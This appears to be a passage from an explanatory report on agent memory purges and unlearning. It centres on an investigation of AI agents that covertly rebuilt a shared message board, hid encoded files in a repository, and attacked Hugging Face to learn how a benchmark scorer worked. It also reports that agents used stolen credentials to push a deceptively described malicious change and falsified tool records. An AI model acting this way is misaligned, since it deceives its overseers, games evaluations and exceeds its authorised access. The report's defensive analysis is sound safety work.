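OpenAI had already erased an earlier board. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, which led to a security investigation the next day. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which it says wiped all the messages. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and some were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours. They could do so because the purge removed the messages but not the agents' ability to write where other agents could read.

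After OpenAI erased the old message board, new agents built another, so they probably didn't learn the habit from old messages. This isn't certain, because agents could also pass files through outside services. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, which suggests that the models' training played a part. The shared repository also gave them the opportunity, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason.

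### What the messages revealed afterwards

Once the investigators had the board, its readable text let them sort messages by purpose, trace them to the agents that wrote them, and compare them with those agents' recorded reasoning. This suggested that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators also traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

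The text had been much less useful to defenders before the first investigation. An outage prompted that investigation, and METR studied a copy of the main board that OpenAI collected on July 20, a week after the period under investigation ended. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so its report doesn't establish whether anyone could have read the messages in time.

Even afterwards, reading was slow and expensive. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One of them missed a large amount of data. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests.

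Software that compared new entries with normal package downloads would probably have detected something wrong without interpreting any message. The same area of the repository held about 18.8 million other entries, and METR's initial impression was that fewer than 5% of them looked like ordinary use.

A defender should list every service where one agent can write and another can read, whatever the service is for. Giving each agent a separate area would close many of these channels, and a limit on unusual writes would expose others. Both measures work only on services the defender controls. During the attack, agents used a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and Hugging Face had to contact Modal to get the agents locked out.

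### Stores that people can't read

Even on the message board, most entries were not sentences. METR identified 5,855 files that agents had encoded and split across more than a million entries. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer. With enough time and the right format, someone could turn most such files back into text or code, but other kinds of memory may have no readable form to recover.

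Ding and colleagues include model parameters, stores of images and other media, and the systems that run the model among the places where an agent's state can live. They warn that a deleted record can survive in a layer derived from it. Three kinds of numerical store need different treatment:

| Store | What it contains | What a reviewer can read | How to remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Numbers that represent a text's meaning, for searching | The original text, if the software kept it | Delete the text and its numbers, then rebuild the index |
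| Cached model states | The model's calculations on text it has already read | The session's text, if a log survives | Discard the cache and recompute it from clean text |
| Learned vectors | Numbers that training has adjusted to steer the model | Often nothing directly | Remove the vector or restore an earlier version |

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Software commonly compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

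sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A result near 1 means the model that produced the vectors represents the two texts as similar. A vector left behind after a purge can therefore reveal roughly what the deleted text was about. A defender can also use this similarity during the purge, by searching the index for vectors close to the deleted entry's and checking whether they belong to paraphrases. The search will produce false matches, because texts with opposite meanings, such as "always offer refunds" and "never offer refunds", may have similar vectors.

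Cached states are harder to edit, as Yao and colleagues found, so the defender should discard everything computed after the bad entry arrived.

Learned vectors can be the hardest to inspect because there may never have been a text version. The model receives the vector v alongside the task x:

y = π([v; x])

Training optimizes the vector v for its effect on the output y, and v need not correspond to any sentence. Hu and colleagues' SALVE method can describe some such vectors in words, but the description may be incomplete. A defender should therefore treat a learned vector much like weights, by keeping old versions and testing the agent with and without it. Unlike most changes to the weights, a separate vector can be removed without disturbing anything else.

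The practical remedy is to keep the source text for every numerical artifact the software derives, and to link each artifact to its source. The defender can then delete the artifacts and rebuild them from clean sources. Customers usually can't do this for caches and indexes inside a provider's service.

### When memories become training data

Developers may want to train a model on an agent's memories so that it no longer has to load them. If θ is the model's original weights, M is the memory store and D(M) is the training data drawn from it, the new weights are

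θ′ = A(θ, D(M))

where A is the training process. Deleting an entry from M afterwards leaves θ′ unchanged. A habit that used to disappear when the tester emptied the store may now appear without it, because training has turned inherited behavior into a weight-level trait.

In their survey of self-evolving agents, Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction. Changes to text are separate and reversible, while changes to weights "cannot be precisely rolled back". A developer can restore the old weights, but this also removes everything else the model has learned since. They argue that a poisoned entry could also start a feedback loop. The entry would influence which examples the agent selects for training, the training would make the model worse at spotting bad entries, and more of them would get into the next round.

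The point about training on memories rests on how such systems work, not on an experiment that trained a model on a poisoned store. In the survey's case study, all 40 test attacks persisted through the process by which Hermes improves itself, which shows why a store's contents may be poor training data. With 40 trials, that result is consistent with a true persistence rate as low as about 93%. It doesn't measure whether the attacks reached a model's weights.

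Reading training data before using it would help catch openly harmful entries, but research on subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking data can also transmit a trait. Transcripts need the same caution as memory entries. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not examine whether the research model behind most of it might have influenced later products, for example by generating training data for them.

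Developers can reduce the risk by waiting before they train on a memory. As an illustration, suppose that defenders find half of the remaining bad entries every 30 days. The share still undetected after p days is

2^(−p/30)

This gives 50% after 30 days, 25% after 60 and 12.5% after 90. In practice, detection would probably slow down, because the remaining entries are harder to recognize. Waiting also keeps recent lessons in text for longer, so the agent has to load them and the defender has to keep checking them.

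Developers should also record which entries went into each training run and save the weights from before it. If a bad entry turns up later, they can go back to the saved weights and repeat the training without it. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole model, but it requires having all the data and repeating every later training step. Putting the new lessons in a separate adapter makes it easier to go back to the earlier weights.

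### What an agent can recover after a purge

An agent whose memory store has been purged may still know the deleted content from training or be able to look it up. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe three channels through which an agent can get such content: its weights, its persistent memory and tools such as web search. Their benchmark, AUBench, uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can't know the facts from its original training.

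The researchers started with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, that had learned about all the authors. They used three unlearning methods to make each model forget ten of those authors. GD lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while continuing to train on the other answers. KL also lowers that probability, but keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model. NPO treats the unwanted answers as examples to avoid. The researchers then gave each model a memory system, an offline search tool or both.

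They scored answers by how many words they shared with the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the correct answer)

If both answers have ten words and share five, the score is 50%. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8% on the authors it was meant to forget and Qwen scored 43.6%. Afterwards, the scores on those authors were:

| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
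|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Average, authors to forget | 29.7 | 33.7 | 12.9 | 20.6 |
| Average, all other authors | 34.9 | 56.8 | 17.3 | 39.8 |

Adding memory raised the score on the forgotten authors in five of the six cases. The paper concludes that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed, but it describes the experiment inconsistently. The main text says the benchmark puts the authors' facts into all three channels, while a diagram caption says the memory and search stores never contained the facts to be forgotten.

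The scores fit the caption better. Memory raised the average by 21.9 points for the other authors but only 4.0 for the forgotten ones. If the store had held equally good information about both groups, the increases should have been closer. The smaller increase might have come from memory helping the models write answers in the expected style, which would raise a score based on shared words even without the missing fact.

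The lower scores with search don't show successful forgetting either, because the models also did worse on the authors they were supposed to remember. On questions about the forgotten authors, Qwen gave blank answers 24.5% to 58.0% of the time. Llama almost always answered, but its answers were worse. An operator who checked only the forgotten authors could mistake this general drop in performance for successful forgetting.

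The clearest lesson is that testing the weights alone can make a method look more effective than it is. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* defines recoverability as the highest average score that any permitted route or strategy can achieve. With weights alone, KL looked like the most effective method on Qwen, at 16.8%. Across the four tested setups, its highest score was 36.9%, compared with 22.0% for GD and 27.5% for NPO, which made it the worst by this measure. These figures are minimums, because other prompts or tools might recover more.

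The experiment cleaned the weights and then added memory, so it didn't test what happens after a memory purge. Wang and colleagues came closer by purging only a medical agent's memory, after which the agent kept most of its answers. Defenders can respond by running the acceptance tests on the complete agent, with its usual tools switched on, and checking the logs to see what it searched for.

If the content comes back through an internal database, the operator can correct the database or block access to the record. If it comes from the public web, the operator can limit searches but can't delete the source. Even after one search is blocked, the agent may still have a habit of looking for the information and could try another tool. For unwanted behavior such as unrequested refunds, enforcing a limit on the action itself is safer because it works wherever the agent got the idea.

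### Whether loaded text can carry a hidden trait

Subliminal learning works through training, so the experiments on it don't show whether text in an agent's context could pass on a hidden trait without training. An entry's exact wording might still affect a successor in ways human readers don't notice.

In the Hugging Face incident, METR observed that agents often seemed to understand very short messages immediately, even when the messages contained too little context to make sense alone. METR suggests that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is some indirect evidence that a reviewer can read every word of a message and understand less than its intended reader, though it isn't evidence of a hidden trait.

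METR also found that its AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description to a private Hugging Face repository, and the analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear. The transcript may have influenced the analyst, or the analyst may have been lenient anyway, since it ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. A defender who uses AI to review memory should try a reviewer from a different model family and have people check some of the original text.

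A direct experiment would need pairs of entries with the same meaning, one written by an agent that has the trait and one by an agent that doesn't. Testers would load each entry into fresh copies of the same model and compare their behavior over many runs. Reviewers would also try to tell which entry in each pair came from the agent with the trait. If the copies behaved differently but the reviewers did no better than chance, the text would contain something that affects behavior and that reviewers couldn't detect.

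Rewriting memory entries with another model might remove an effect that depends on their exact wording, but not one that depends on their meaning. Zha and Wang found that harmful instructions can be designed to survive summarizing and paraphrasing, although they published no figures.

### Which failures engineering can repair

Better software could repair a good deal of this, but some of the problem remains whenever the defender has no access to a store.

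| Problem | What better engineering can do | What remains without access |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in other agents | Stop their text from returning to the defender's own stores | The outside copies |
| Unlisted stores | Separate agents' storage and detect unusual writes | Boards on other companies' services |
| Memory that isn't text | Keep source text and rebuild the numbers from it | Caches and indexes that only a provider controls |
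| Training on memories | Delay training, log the data and save earlier weights | Models that someone else trained on the text |
| Recovery after a purge | Test the complete agent and restrict its actions | Public sources and other people's databases |

Many of the repairs in the middle column are untested in real products. They also have to be in place before something goes wrong, because defenders can't look up which memories went into a training run if nobody logged them. Full access wouldn't settle whether loaded text can carry a hidden trait, because defenders still wouldn't know what to look for.

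Defenders can sometimes gain access they lack at first. The agents in the Hugging Face attack lost their rented computing environment once the companies involved worked together, but they had already used it for about four days. Defenders can agree in advance with providers and partners on who to contact, what each company will delete and how it will confirm the deletion. For copies on machines whose owners are unknown or won't cooperate, the only reliable control is to limit what an agent can send out.
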